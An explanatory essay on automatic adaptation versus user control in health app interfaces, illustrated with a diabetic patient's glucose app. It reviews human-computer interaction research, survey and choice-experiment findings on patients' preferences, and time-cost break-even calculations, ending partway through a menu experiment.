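# User control and automatic adaptation in AI-driven health interfaces

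## What adaptive health interfaces change, and who controls the change

An adaptive health interface is a screen in a health app or a clinical system that changes its layout, content or prompts in response to stored information about the person using it. The information may be taps, typing errors, stated goals or readings from a glucose sensor. The changes can range from larger type to a new home page. Researchers have built such interfaces for people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease, dementia and heart disease, and for the clinicians who treat them. *Designing Adaptive User Interfaces for mHealth Applications Targeting Chronic Disease* (Wang, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the interfaces for patients follow either fixed rules or a predictive algorithm. A language model can now control the changes instead. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards*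 (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype in which GPT-5-mini keeps redrawing a personal health dashboard based on the user's likes, dislikes, drags and mouse pauses.

Suppose that Ruth, who is 67 and has type 2 diabetes and weakening eyesight, uses a glucose app. On Monday morning it opens on six tiles, with the glucose log at the top left, where it has been since she installed the app. The type is too small for her, but she taps the log without looking. Overnight the system analyzes a month of records. Ruth zooms in most mornings and opens the step count every day, but she opens the glucose log only two or three times a week, although her nurse has asked for a daily reading. On Tuesday the type is larger, the step count is at the top left, and the glucose log is behind a button marked "More".

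Ruth can now read the screen without having to find a text-size setting she never knew existed. Her step count is one tap away. But she opens the wrong tile and has to search for the log, perhaps wondering whether the nurse removed it or she broke something. If she gives up, the clinic loses a reading. On Wednesday she will look before she taps, and this extra effort is easy to miss because she makes it even on days when the system does nothing.

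### Who makes the change

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, sort interfaces by whether they change during use and, if they do, by who controls the change. Their terms, applied to Ruth's app, come out like this:

- *Static*: the interface does not change during use. Monday's screen stays as it is.
- *Adaptive*: the system changes the interface without an explicit request from the user. This is what happened overnight.
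- *Adaptable*: the user changes the interface by hand. Ruth drags the step count to the top herself.
- *Mixed-initiative*: system and user share control. The app proposes moving the step count, and Ruth accepts or declines.

More than one of these labels can apply to the same product. Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, describes a web-browsing aid for older adults from IBM Research that lets the user control the layout of text columns but adjusts some keyboard settings automatically. The labels therefore fit individual changes better than whole products, and a buyer will learn more by asking a vendor about the text size, the tile order and the reminders separately than by asking whether the product is adaptive.

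Any automatic change relies on a user model, the system's stored picture of a person's habits, abilities, goals or health. Jameson separates building the model from applying it, and errors can occur at either step. For example, a system may correctly record that Ruth seldom opens the log, then draw the unjustified conclusion that she does not need it.

### What changes

Wang and colleagues group the changes in health apps into presentation, content and behaviour. Presentation covers how the app looks and sounds, such as Ruth's larger type. Content covers what information appears and how complex it is. For example, the dashboard of Santilli and colleagues can promote or drop any of fourteen health metrics. Wang and colleagues also count rearranging interface elements as content, though many designers would call it presentation. Behaviour covers how the app works with the user, including navigation,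 input methods, exercise difficulty and persuasion style. Wang and colleagues give the example of a diabetes app that normally shows a standard home page. During hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, the app closes off non-essential sections and shows an emergency-contact button.

These changes also differ in granularity, meaning how much of the interface one change affects. A small change might move a single tile. Wang and colleagues warn that when colours, fonts, menus and the position of key features all change together, users may feel they have been given a different app.

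### Properties that are easy to confuse

Predictability is how easily a user can correctly anticipate what the interface will do next, and stability is how rarely the interface changes. The two often rise and fall together, but Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, point out that an interface can have one without the other. A list of recently used functions may change after every tap, yet anyone can work out what will be in it. An app that moves one tile every few months, for reasons the user cannot see, is stable but unpredictable.

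Adaptation accuracy is the share of a system's changes that offer what the user needs. Even when a system is accurate, its user may be unable to foresee the next change. In health interfaces, measuring accuracy also requires deciding what counts as need. Tuesday's layout is good if need means what Ruth taps next, but a mistake if it means what her nurse asked for.

Controllability is a user's ability to set, refuse or reverse changes. A system can be predictable without being controllable. Jameson's example is the Smart Menus in Microsoft's software from around 2000, which hid options that a person seldom used. Someone who picked a hidden option could be certain that it would move to the main part of the menu, but could not stop it from moving. Findlater and McGrenere note that the only controls were switching the whole feature off and erasing its stored data.

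Perceived control is the user's sense of being in charge. A settings page gives Ruth controllability, but it doesn't make her feel in control if she never finds it. An approval box that she dismisses without reading might make her feel in control without giving her controllability.

Transparency here means that the user can see that a change was made, why, and from what data. Jameson avoids the word because it has incompatible meanings, and engineers also call a process transparent when nobody notices it. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on what the system does, and more of it is not always better. Jameson observes that users who overrate the system's competence will rely on it too much, while those who underrate it will miss its benefits. An honest explanation of a bad inference should lower trust.

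### Command or delegation

In early 1997, computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from those debates, still sets out the main positions.

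Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users see the objects of interest on the screen and act on them by pointing. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its result appears within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples was LifeLines, which his group was then adapting to medical records. It shows a patient's consultations, conditions, hospital stays and medications in one overview, from which the user can open the details. He argued that users can see patterns in such a display that no programmer could have told an agent to look for. His deeper reason was that people who understand the display and can predict what their actions will do are willing to take responsibility for the result. He feared that talk of intelligent agents would let them blame the computer.

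Maes defended software agents, which are programs that learn a person's habits and interests, keep running in the background and take the initiative. She argued that the information people have to deal with was growing and constantly changing, that most users had no training, and that nobody can keep adding sliders and buttons forever. Past some point people delegate, as they do to assistants and car mechanics. Better controls do not remove this need, because people would rather not do some jobs even with perfect tools. She accepted that people who delegate learn less about the task and give up control over its details, but she thought the trade-off was fair if the job gets done tolerably well.

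Maes conceded that agents complement a good interface rather than replace it, and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive interfaces. In his view, the visible interface should stay predictable, but the software beneath it may adapt freely, much as a car engine adjusts to temperature while the pedal works the same way every day.

Users lose almost nothing by letting the IBM browsing aid control one of its keyboard settings, the delay before a held key begins to repeat. People with unsteady hands may need a long delay, but they seldom know the right value, and for some of them it changes from day to day. The system estimates the value from their typing and adjusts it cautiously. The evaluation that Jameson cites found no sign that the keyboard became unpredictable.

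The most relevant exchange for health began when an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she had worked on problems where a wrong suggestion does little harm, because it is very hard to build an agent that is always right. Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, and that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. So Maes did not argue for using agents in high-stakes medicine. But a health app can mix low and high stakes on the same screen. Misplacing a step count is as harmless as a bad film recommendation, while misplacing a glucose log is not.

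### Why leaving it to the user is not enough

An adaptable interface lets people arrange the screen themselves, so nothing moves without their knowledge, but many people never customise it. Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, followed 51 staff members of a computing project at MIT for four months. They had powerful workstations and a highly customisable system, yet many made no use of the options. Lack of time was the reason 63% gave, and 33% said the software was too hard to modify. Those who did customise often did so to keep things as they were, for example by making a new version behave like the old one.

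Estimates of how many people customise their word processor differ widely. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) recalls asking people in the early days of personal computers to send in their Microsoft Word settings files. Several hundred did, and his often-quoted result is that fewer than 5% had changed anything. The count was informal, though people had to find the file on their disk, which should if anything have favoured confident users. A more careful study, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996), collected the configurations of 101 WordPerfect users who did not know that customisation was the subject, and found that 92% had customised something.

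Details in the WordPerfect study partly reconcile the two. 77% of the participants changed a row of buttons that was easy to edit, but only 4% changed the menus. Heavy users customised most. "Few users customise" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is safer to say that people make easy changes to tools they use all day, which does not describe a glucose app that someone opens for a minute each morning.

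Studies closer to health had similar findings, though their groups were small. Only six of the 15 patients in *Implementing Smartphone Tutorials for Patients With Severe Glaucoma* (2023) used larger or bolder text on their phones, although all had a disease that destroys sight. The median number of accessibility features in use rose from one to two after they watched instructional videos, but in so small a group that difference could easily be chance. *Changing Technology Use, Confidence, and Support Needs Among Older Adults* (2026) found through interviews in British retirement villages that residents rarely used accessibility settings, medication reminders or health tracking.

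Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Participants in *Citizen-Led Personalization of User Interfaces* (2024) had a tool for altering web pages, but mostly made minimal changes for themselves, and several found it hard to imagine what could be different. People do say they want control. Customisation came up in every focus group in *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression* (2025), but those participants wanted to set which data the app tracks, who sees the data and how often questionnaires arrive. Most people can have a view on these settings without imagining a better layout.

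Better defaults help, and some users see them as the priority. Several people with disabilities who tried customisable charts for *Towards softerware* (2025) worried that designers would use customisation as an excuse to keep shipping inaccessible charts. But any default has limits, since some participants in the same study chose options that others had called inaccessible to them.

### The trade-off

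When an interface changes automatically, users spend less effort configuring it and more effort anticipating what it will do. Configuring means finding out that an option exists, choosing a value, making the change, and repeating this when circumstances shift. Anticipating means checking before acting, searching for what has moved, and working out why. Configuring takes occasional bursts of effort that people can postpone indefinitely, while anticipating takes a little effort at every use.

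How much effort an interface change demands depends on how practised the user is. Skilled users operate a fixed layout with little or no attention, and Jameson notes that even a minor deviation can make this impossible or error-prone. Older adults may need even more effort. *Technology Caregiving* (2026) reports that they tend to look at the centre of the screen and overlook side drawers and tab menus, so they may not find a function that moves to the edge. Elective adaptation reduces the effort by leaving the original controls in place, so the user can ignore a change. Findlater and Gajos point out that the user still has to glance at the new spot to see whether it contains anything useful. Mixed-initiative adaptation requires less anticipation but adds interruptions, and experiments with menus have produced mixed results on whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

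Automatic change gives someone who would never have opened the settings page a setting she would otherwise have gone without. It saves her no effort, because she was not spending any on configuration. For Ruth, the fair comparison is therefore between Tuesday's screen and Monday's, not the screen she would have built if she were ideally diligent.

### What is different about health

Patients' abilities can change over the course of an illness. Many chronic diseases flare and subside, and diabetes can damage sight and nerves over the years, so a text or button size that suits someone now may be wrong months later. With an adaptable interface, patients have to redo the settings themselves when they have just become more ill. This is the best argument for automatic adaptation in health interfaces, but a worsening patient is also badly placed to relearn a screen that has changed.

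The stakes of automatic adaptation vary, and they are high in the hypoglycaemia app. Its emergency page removes choices when low blood sugar may be clouding the user's thinking, which seems right. But Shneiderman's remark about emergencies applies here, because users will not have practised on a page that appears only in a crisis. Letting them open it at other times would meet most of this objection. The change also depends on a single condition that patients can learn, so it is far easier to foresee than a layout based on a month of taps.

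What people need can also differ from what they prefer or do. One patient interviewed by Wang and colleagues admitted to sometimes being too lazy to log blood sugar, and asked, "Will the adaptation hide this important function because I don't use it a lot?" A music app can reasonably hide what people ignore, but a health app may hide something they need. The prototype by Santilli and colleagues goes further and removes any metric that the user dislikes, whatever else the system knows. This rule respects the user's control and avoids infuriating people by bringing back what they have rejected, but it would also remove a blood-pressure tile that a patient may dislike because the readings are bad.

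Weaker signals are even harder to interpret. The same prototype records when the mouse rests on a tile for more than half a second and tends to enlarge tiles that hold the user's attention, although its designers acknowledge that a long pause can mean confusion as easily as interest. They have not tested whether the rearrangements help anyone. Even if the system interpreted Ruth's behaviour perfectly, it could not detect that her nurse wants a glucose reading every day, so someone with clinical knowledge has to set it to keep the glucose log in place.

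## Finding out which automatic changes patients accept

*Patients' Perceptions of mHealth Apps* (Vo, Auroy and Sarradon-Eck, 2019) reviewed 43 interview and focus-group studies and found that patients saw poor personalisation as one of the apps' four main weaknesses. But designers cannot tell from this finding what to change, how often, or whether to ask first. A patient who wants a more personalised app may still be angry if it moves her glucose log behind a "More" button.

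Interviews about a prototype bring out people's reasons, surveys show how common a view is, and choice experiments measure what people would give up to get what they want. A group at Monash University in Melbourne has used all three methods with people who have chronic diseases.

### Letting people try a change

To develop design guidelines, Wang and colleagues built a prototype that adapted its presentation, content and behaviour. Participants watched a short video about each kind of change, then tried it themselves, with a researcher there to help. Some joined focus groups, which bring out shared attitudes, and others had individual interviews, which leave more room for personal experience.

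The researchers analysed each round before recruiting for the next. Most focus-group participants in the first round were older adults, who found the steps for adapting the app confusing and preferred it to adapt automatically. One much younger participant wanted to do the adapting, so the researchers recruited more young people for the second round. If they had stopped after the first round, they might have concluded that patients don't want to adapt the app themselves.

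They came to distinguish active users from passive ones. Active users tried different data sources to see how the system would respond, and were willing to review its suggestions. Passive users stopped exploring once the screen was good enough, and some tolerated most of what the system did. People who considered themselves experts in their own condition were keener to explore the options, while those with severe symptoms wanted simplicity and more help. One participant objected mainly to repetition: "you don’t want to have to go through all those settings again."

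Older people gave a different answer when the task was smaller. For *Designing an Adaptive Web Navigation Interface for Users with Variable Pointing Performance*, Martin-Hammond, Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 27 people: ten aged 65 or over, five with early Parkinson's disease, and twelve aged 18 to 34. Most had occasional trouble with a mouse, such as slipping off a target or clicking on the wrong thing. Each tried a browser extension that could enlarge a web page and considered three ways of starting it: the system enlarges the page automatically, the system offers and the user confirms, or the user enlarges it manually. Of the participants, 78% preferred to confirm first, and people in all three groups wanted the final say.

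They wanted this control even though 85% were confident that the system could give accurate help. They doubted that it would know how they personally wanted the task done. A woman with Parkinson's disease compared it to her iPad, which changes her words. One young man would accept a single small automatic change, but after that he wanted the computer to ask. A vendor who cites accuracy figures therefore doesn't address patients' worries about control.

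The two studies are easier to reconcile if these older participants wanted some control over changes but didn't want to do much work. Adapting the Monash prototype took several steps, while confirming an enlargement takes one click. But participants in the pointing study were judging the idea more than their experience of it, because the extension showed its notices when they clicked on links, whether or not they had made an error, and each person used it in only one session. Someone who has to confirm the same enlargement every morning may come to prefer having it happen automatically.

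Martin-Hammond and colleagues also compared three notices. A dialog box was preferred by 63% of people, and a bar with text and buttons by 30%. Nobody liked the third, a thin red bar that signalled a problem without explaining it. The red bar also gave people no way to accept or refuse help, so the comparison does not show whether they wanted information, control or both.

### Asking about an app that does not exist yet

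Researchers can also describe a planned system and ask what people would want from it. In *Artificial intelligence-informed mobile mental health apps for young people*, Götzl, Hiller and colleagues (2022) did this with eight people in Germany aged 15 to 20. The planned app would gather data during the day and use a neural network to choose mental health exercises for each user.

All eight wanted to control how far the AI personalised the app. One called this "personalized personalization", meaning that users decide, ideally when they first open the app, when personalisation starts and how far it goes. Two wanted to change the setting later, for example to bring back suggestions they had dismissed. Two others wanted personalisation to start only once the AI was "smart enough", because poor early suggestions would put them off.

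These demands did not come from hostility to AI. In an accompanying survey of 666 people aged 16 to 25, Götzl and colleagues found that only 19% felt negative about AI in health apps. The focus groups also did not want a long setup process, which one participant said would annoy her. A simple choice between a few degrees of personalisation would meet their demands and keep setup short, if users can change it later, because on the first day they have not yet seen what each degree does.

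Eight people recruited through personal networks cannot represent young people in general. The discussions also took place in spring 2020, before chatbots were part of everyday life. They concerned which exercises the app would suggest, not the layout of its interface, and a teenager who insists on choosing how far an AI guides her mental health training may not care whether she or the AI arranges the home page.

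### How many want to be involved

Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 people with chronic diseases who had used health apps. When asked how much initiative they wanted to take, 54% chose a semi-automatic system, 38% an automatic one and 8% a manual one. The researchers found no significant link between these choices and age, gender, nationality, education or disease.

The 90 people were not a random sample of patients, and only 14 of them were 55 or older. Even if the sample had been random, the true shares could plausibly lie between 44% and 65% for semi-automatic, 28% and 48% for automatic, and 4% and 15% for manual. The result is therefore good evidence that few people want to do all the work themselves, but weaker evidence that most want to share control. The low share for manual fits how rarely people customise software they use only briefly.

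A bigger problem is that the survey defined the semi-automatic option vaguely, as "you and the system collaborate to achieve adaptation". This could mean approving each change, setting limits in advance or correcting the system afterwards, so the 54% who chose it did not necessarily want to approve each change. The survey illustrated adaptive interfaces with an exercise app that enlarges its text and buttons while the user runs, and an app for people with Parkinson's disease in which users set the text size themselves. Neither example showed a system and a user sharing control, so respondents had to imagine how the semi-automatic option would work.

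The list also had no option for an app that never changes, although respondents could write in another answer. The survey therefore shows how people would like an app to adapt if it must, but not whether they want it to adapt at all.

Questions about particular changes and data gave more useful answers. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and 59% chose making content easier to understand, 58% chose changing the graphic design and 47% chose rearranging the page. As the basis for these changes, 59% chose physiological measurements such as heart rate, but only 38% chose data on their interaction with the interface, such as clicks and browsing time. Respondents would not necessarily refuse the options they left unticked, but these figures should still worry anyone building a dashboard that rearranges itself according to taps and mouse pauses.

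A better survey would name a specific change and include doing nothing as an option. Ruth's survey could include this question: "You zoom in most mornings. Should the app enlarge the text itself, ask you first, show you the setting, or do nothing?" A second question could offer the same choices for the order of the tiles. She may well want the app to enlarge text automatically but leave her glucose log where it is, and a question about how much initiative she wants the app to take wouldn't reveal that.

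### Turning the answers into guidelines

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into nine guidelines. The guideline on control recommends a single place where users can configure every adaptive feature, turn each one on or off, and schedule when it may act. It also suggests introducing adaptation step by step. The guideline on willingness recommends asking new users whether they want an active mode, in which they control the settings, or a passive mode, which relies on defaults and needs little input. The guideline on granularity proposes three tiers. Users start with basics such as text size and contrast, can then rearrange the dashboard, and can make changes across the whole app only at the most advanced tier.

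The researchers tested drafts of the guidelines on 20 of their earlier participants and then on 43 software practitioners. Both groups rated control "important", the second-highest rating. They gave the highest, "critical", to helping users understand and use the adaptations. Some patients had trouble with the words "autonomy" and "granularity", which is a good reason to keep both out of a patient survey. Of the practitioners, 40% had two years' experience or less, and they were judging written advice rather than apps that followed it.

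To test the guidelines on real products, one evaluator applied them to four diabetes apps while another applied an established set of usability guidelines. The first evaluator found 33 problems with an average severity of 3.2 out of 5, and the second found 49 with an average of 1.5. Because only one person used each set, the difference may be due to the evaluators rather than the guidelines.

User reviews of two of these apps show that user control can have drawbacks. Gluroo lets people customise its interface elements, notifications and navigation. Many reviewers praised this, but others complained of clutter, and one called the interface "overwhelming and difficult to navigate". mySugr lets people hide and reorder their data-entry fields and restore the full list with one button. Its reviewers praised the flexible setup, though some wanted more options for tracking food.

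People can also feel in charge without using any settings. Cotter, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the Influence of eHealth on Autonomy, Competence, and Relatedness*, interviewed 22 older adults who had used an online health system in a trial. These users linked their sense of autonomy to content they could open whenever they wanted. So keeping all of an app's content available at any time may make users feel more in control than adding another page of settings would.

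### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose between designs that each offer some of what they want. In a survey that asks whether they want control, ease of use and stability, they can say yes to all three. *User-Centric Requirements Prioritization in mHealth Applications* (Wang, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment with 186 people who had chronic conditions and used health apps.

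The researchers first chose six attributes of an adaptive app from a literature review and their earlier interviews. Four attributes had two levels and two had three, which makes 2⁴ × 3² = 144 possible designs. Since nobody could compare them all, the researchers selected 18 designs that would still let them estimate the effect of each attribute, and paired these into nine questions. In each question, the participant had to choose between two versions of the same app.

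Ruth, for instance, might choose between an app that makes small changes every week and gives her extensive control, and one that makes broad changes every month and gives her little control. That single choice would not show which difference mattered to her. But the combinations vary from question to question, so researchers can separate the effects of the attributes over many choices.

Four people tried the survey first and found some of its terms confusing, so the researchers simplified the language and added a comprehension check. They also repeated one question to test consistency, and 17 participants, or 9%, changed their answer. Someone who picks at random between two options will repeat their answer half the time, so if guessing explains all 17 changes, about 34 people were probably guessing. Leaving out the 17 made little difference to the results.

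A logit model scores each design by adding up the contributions of its attributes. Each contribution depends on a coefficient, which is positive if people tend to choose designs with more of that attribute and negative if they tend to avoid them. If design A scores *d* points more than design B, the probability that someone chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The software searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

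An ordinary logit model uses the same coefficients for everyone, while a mixed logit model lets them differ from person to person and estimates the average and spread of each coefficient. To do this, the software draws many possible sets of preferences, calculates how likely the observed choices would be under each, and averages the results. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 draws.

### What the 186 patients chose

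The table gives the levels and average coefficients from the experiment. The last two columns compare each coefficient with the one for usability, first using the ratio from direct division and then using the ratio Wang and colleagues printed.

| Attribute | Levels, from first to last | Coefficient | Divided by 0.704 | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Unpredictable and has to be learned; easy and familiar | 0.704 | 100% | Reference |
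| Controllability | Limited; extensive | 0.279 | 40% | 40% |
| Frequency of change | Once when user logs in; weekly; monthly | 0.263 | 37% | 37% |
| Granularity | Broad changes; small changes | 0.221 | 31% | 31% |
| Use of the function | Less than once a week; several times a day | −0.229 | −33% | −0.3% |
| Caregiver involvement | No access; limited access; joint use | −0.330 | −47% | −5% |

Suppose two apps differ only in usability. Someone with average preferences would have a 67% probability of choosing the familiar one over the unpredictable one. If the unpredictable app also offers extensive control while the familiar one offers little, the familiar app's lead shrinks to 0.704 − 0.279 = 0.425, and the probability falls to 60%. Extensive control therefore only partly makes up for unpredictability.

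The ratio for control is 0.279 / 0.704, or about 40%. Moving from limited to extensive control is therefore worth about 40% as much to the average participant as moving from an unpredictable app to a familiar one. Wang and colleagues describe this as the percentage of usability that people are willing to trade, but the experiment offered only two levels of usability, so participants could not choose to give up 40% of it.

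Each attribute with three levels has only one coefficient, which suggests that the model treats the levels as equal steps. If so, the frequency coefficient of 0.263 is the value of a single step, such as from weekly to monthly changes, and the full range is worth twice as much, or about 75% of usability. Ranking frequency below control because 37% is less than 40% would then compare half of frequency's range with all of control's.

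### What the attributes measured

The name of the most important attribute is misleading, because its levels mostly measure predictability and familiarity. The poor level describes an "unpredictable" app that users have to learn because of the adaptations, and the good level describes an easy app with a familiar interface. This contrast doesn't show how much people would value a change that makes an app easier to use, such as larger type for someone with weak eyesight. The high coefficient therefore supports keeping Ruth's tiles where they are, but it isn't an argument against enlarging her text.

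The first level of frequency is also ambiguous. "Once when user logs in" could mean a single adjustment at the first login or a new one at every login. These are opposite ends of the scale, so participants who read it differently were answering different questions. The step from weekly to monthly is clear, but the published results don't include its separate effect.

Wang and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient for function use as reluctance to see frequently used functions change, which is plausible because people have the strongest habits with the functions they use most. They explain the caregiver result by suggesting that patients who have help may see less need for adaptation. But the caregiver levels describe how much access caregivers have to the app, not whether they can alter it. A patient may have rejected joint use to keep her readings private, and might still welcome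 a daughter's help with the text size.

The model also leaves out interactions between attributes, so it cannot show whether people want more control when changes are broad, or whether they tolerate frequent changes if those changes are small. Designers would need to know both before deciding which changes require permission.

### Where the numbers disagree

The printed ratios for caregivers and frequently used functions do not match the coefficients. Dividing −0.330 by 0.704 gives −47%, not −5%, and dividing −0.229 by 0.704 gives −33%, not −0.3%. The second error looks like a proportion of −0.3 with a percent sign added. These errors affect the conclusions, because Wang and colleagues describe the negative value of both attributes as slight. Going by the coefficients, one step up in caregiver involvement matters more to the average participant than moving from limited to extensive control.

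The researchers also calculated importance scores, which should show how much each attribute influenced the choices. For people in poor health, these are 0.617 for usability, 0.370 for granularity and 0.013 for control. They add up to 1, so they apparently leave out the other three attributes. Control also has the lowest score in every group, although the ratios for the whole sample rank it directly after usability. Among these three attributes, the main coefficients would give control a share of 23% and granularity 18%. Buyers and designers should therefore use the coefficients instead of the importance scores.

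The estimates of how much people differ are harder to believe. For usability, the average is 0.704 and the standard deviation is 3.137. If preferences follow a bell curve, as such models usually assume, about 41% of patients would prefer the unpredictable app to the familiar one. The standard deviation also conflicts with the average's published standard error of 0.064. With 186 people, the standard error should be at least 3.137 / √186, or 0.23.

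The same conflict affects every attribute except control. If the spreads are correct, only the averages for usability and control clearly differ from zero. If the standard errors are correct, all six do, but the experiment shows little about how much patients disagree. In either case, the preferences for familiarity and control are the safest results to build on.

### Differences by age, health and coping style

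Wang and colleagues also fitted separate models for different groups. Coping style here means whether people deal with stress by facing it or by avoiding it. The table shows how much each group valued three attributes as a percentage of the value it placed on usability.

| Group | Extensive control | Less frequent change | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| Older | 25% | 49% | 35% |
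| Good health | 57% | 41% | 22% |
| Poor health | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| Positive coping | 85% | 28% | 22% |
| Negative coping | 19% | 44% | 36% |

Older participants seem to have cared more about infrequent change, and younger ones about control. People in poor health put more weight on small changes, and people with a positive coping style put by far the most weight on control. These results broadly fit the interviews, in which sicker participants wanted simplicity and self-described experts in their condition wanted to explore.

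But the researchers warn that these differences are only descriptive, because they calculated no confidence intervals for the ratios and ran no significance tests. Some groups were also small. The negative coping group had at most 47 of the 186 participants. A high ratio can mean either that a group cares a lot about control or that it cares less about usability. The comparison of men and women is even less reliable, because the 24% for control is the men's figure in the table but the women's in the text.

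These differences are a reason to recruit people of different ages and states of health for a study and to offer them different degrees of control, but not to give everyone over 45 fewer settings. An app can ask new users how involved they want to be, which is more reliable than guessing from their age and far less intrusive than trying to infer their coping style.

### What people say and what they do

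Participants in a choice experiment can choose extensive control without spending the time it takes to use it in an app. Many people who never customise their software say they lack that time, and a participant who picks the controllable app in a survey may never customise it either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical choices may not match real ones.

The drawbacks of automatic change are just as hard to imagine. A participant can read that an interface is "unpredictable" without having reached for a tile that has moved. She may overestimate the annoyance, because people get used to some changes, or underestimate it, because she would have to check for changes every time she opened the app. Laboratory experiments can measure the errors and delays these changes cause, but a questionnaire cannot.

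The Monash surveys probably also miss people who have given up on health apps. Both recruited people with experience of such apps, and the choice experiment required regular use. In the German survey by Götzl and colleagues, 29% of the young people who had tried health apps used none of their installed ones regularly. If confusing changes drove some patients away, a survey of those who stayed will make the changes look more acceptable than they were.

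Clinicians should decide which functions must stay on the screen, such as Ruth's glucose log, before anyone surveys patients, because a survey can't settle that clinical question.

Stated preferences are most useful for choosing which designs to test. If patients say they want to confirm changes, the designer can build a version that requires confirmation and record how quickly patients respond and how often they accept, refuse or later reverse the proposed changes. The designer can then see, for example, whether a patient who asked to approve every change taps "OK" within half a second each time.

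## Working out whether a change saves more effort than it costs

Patients may approve of a change that slows them down. To find out whether a change saves time overall, a designer has to compare the time it saves when it is right with the time it loses when it is wrong, and account for how often each happens. Most of the evidence comes from human factors, the study of how people use machines. Researchers ran the main experiments between 1994 and 2010, on desktop computers and a driving simulator rather than phones, and few of the participants were patients.

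### The break-even rule

Suppose that a task, such as opening the glucose log, normally takes *b* seconds. When an automatic change offers what the user needs, the task takes only *a* seconds. When it doesn't, the task takes the normal time plus an extra *c* seconds, which the user spends looking in the wrong place and recovering. If *p* is the adaptation accuracy, the average time with the change is:

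*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *c*)

The change saves time if this average is less than *b*. Rearranging the terms gives the break-even rule:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c* − *a*)

Suppose that Ruth needs 3.0 seconds to open a tile on the unchanged screen and 1.7 seconds when the app guesses right. In one design, the app copies the tile it expects her to need into a row at the top and leaves the original where it was. If a wrong guess adds 0.5 seconds for a glance at the row, the break-even accuracy is 0.5 / (3.0 + 0.5 − 1.7), or 28%. The app can therefore be wrong more than two-thirds of the time and still save her time on average.

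If the app moves the tiles instead of copying them, she spends 4 seconds searching behind the "More" button after a wrong guess. The break-even accuracy rises to 4 / (3.0 + 4 − 1.7), or 75%. An algorithm that is right 60% of the time would save her about 0.6 seconds per use in the copying design but add about 0.8 seconds in the moving design. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what happens after a wrong guess.

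The rule includes the time lost to misses but not the time users spend looking before every tap. If this check adds *k* seconds to every use, the break-even accuracy becomes (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c* − *a*). A check of 0.3 seconds raises the threshold from 28% to 44% in the copying design, and from 75% to 81% in the moving design. If checking takes longer than the 1.3 seconds that a right guess saves, no accuracy is high enough. Designers can measure the effect of checking by timing people on the changed screen, but not by counting taps alone.

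### How accuracy changes behaviour

The rule treats *a* as fixed, but correct suggestions also help people less when the system is often wrong. In *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, Tsandilas and schraefel (2005) asked 12 people to find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50 names. The system highlighted four or eight names, and the researchers controlled how often these included the right one. When the right name was highlighted, people took an average of 2.3 seconds to select it if the system was always right, but 2.7 seconds if it was right only 60% of the time. Nine of the 12 believed the 60% system was wrong more than half the time.

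With plain highlighting, people took 8.7 seconds to find a name that the system had failed to highlight. At 60% accuracy, the average is roughly 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 × 8.7 = 5.1 seconds, so highlighting saves time if finding a name in an ordinary list takes longer. Tsandilas and schraefel did not time an ordinary list, but they argued that finding a name in one would be no faster than finding a name the system had failed to highlight. That is plausible for highlighting, which leaves every item in place, but it would be a poor assumption for a screen that moves or hides tiles.

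### Costs that users pay once

Some of the effort comes at the start, when users relearn a layout or set one up by hand. Dividing the time this takes by the time saved per use gives the number of uses needed to recover it. If a moved tile confuses Ruth for a total of 30 seconds and then saves her half a second per use, she needs 60 uses to break even. A clerk might use the tile 60 times in a day, but Ruth opens the app once each morning, so she needs two months. If the app rearranges itself every month, she loses more time than she saves.

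Setting up an interface by hand can soon save more time than it takes. In *What Role Can Adaptive Support Play in an Adaptable System?*, Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) simulated people setting up a reduced version of Microsoft Word, using standard times for finding, pointing and clicking. In most cases, the simulated users recovered the setup time within 20 repetitions of a task. Novices recovered it soonest because long menus slow them down most. But the simulated users already knew exactly which functions they would need, so the setup time didn't include time spent deciding.

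### An experiment with three kinds of menu

Findlater and McGrenere had 27 students use a static, an adaptive and an adaptable menu to compare the three. Each was a split menu, which has a section at the top that holds up to four items for quick access.

In the static menu, the top section held the four items that the participant would need most often during the task, which no designer could know in advance. The adaptive menu started with the same four items but could move items in and out of the section after every selection, based on how often and how recently the participant had used them. The adaptable menu's top section started empty, and participants could fill it by clicking arrow buttons.

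The researchers based the task on records of an administrative assistant's use of Microsoft Word. Each participant got 200 menu selections, about four weeks of her work, with the names disguised so that "File", for example, became "Cities". A prompt on the screen showed which item to select. Participants went through the same 200 selections twice with each menu, first as practice and then as the test, and could customise the adaptable menu during the break.

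| Menu | First block | Second block | Second block, 22 who customised | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 s | 307 s | 302 s | 4 |
| Adaptable | 411 s (not yet customised) | 319 s | 301 s | 15 |
| Adaptive | 354 s | 332 s | 327 s | 8 |

In the second block, participants took 25 seconds longer with the adaptive menu than with the static one. That is only an eighth of a second per selection, but the static menu was significantly faster whichever menu people used first. Participants made about seven errors per block with each menu.

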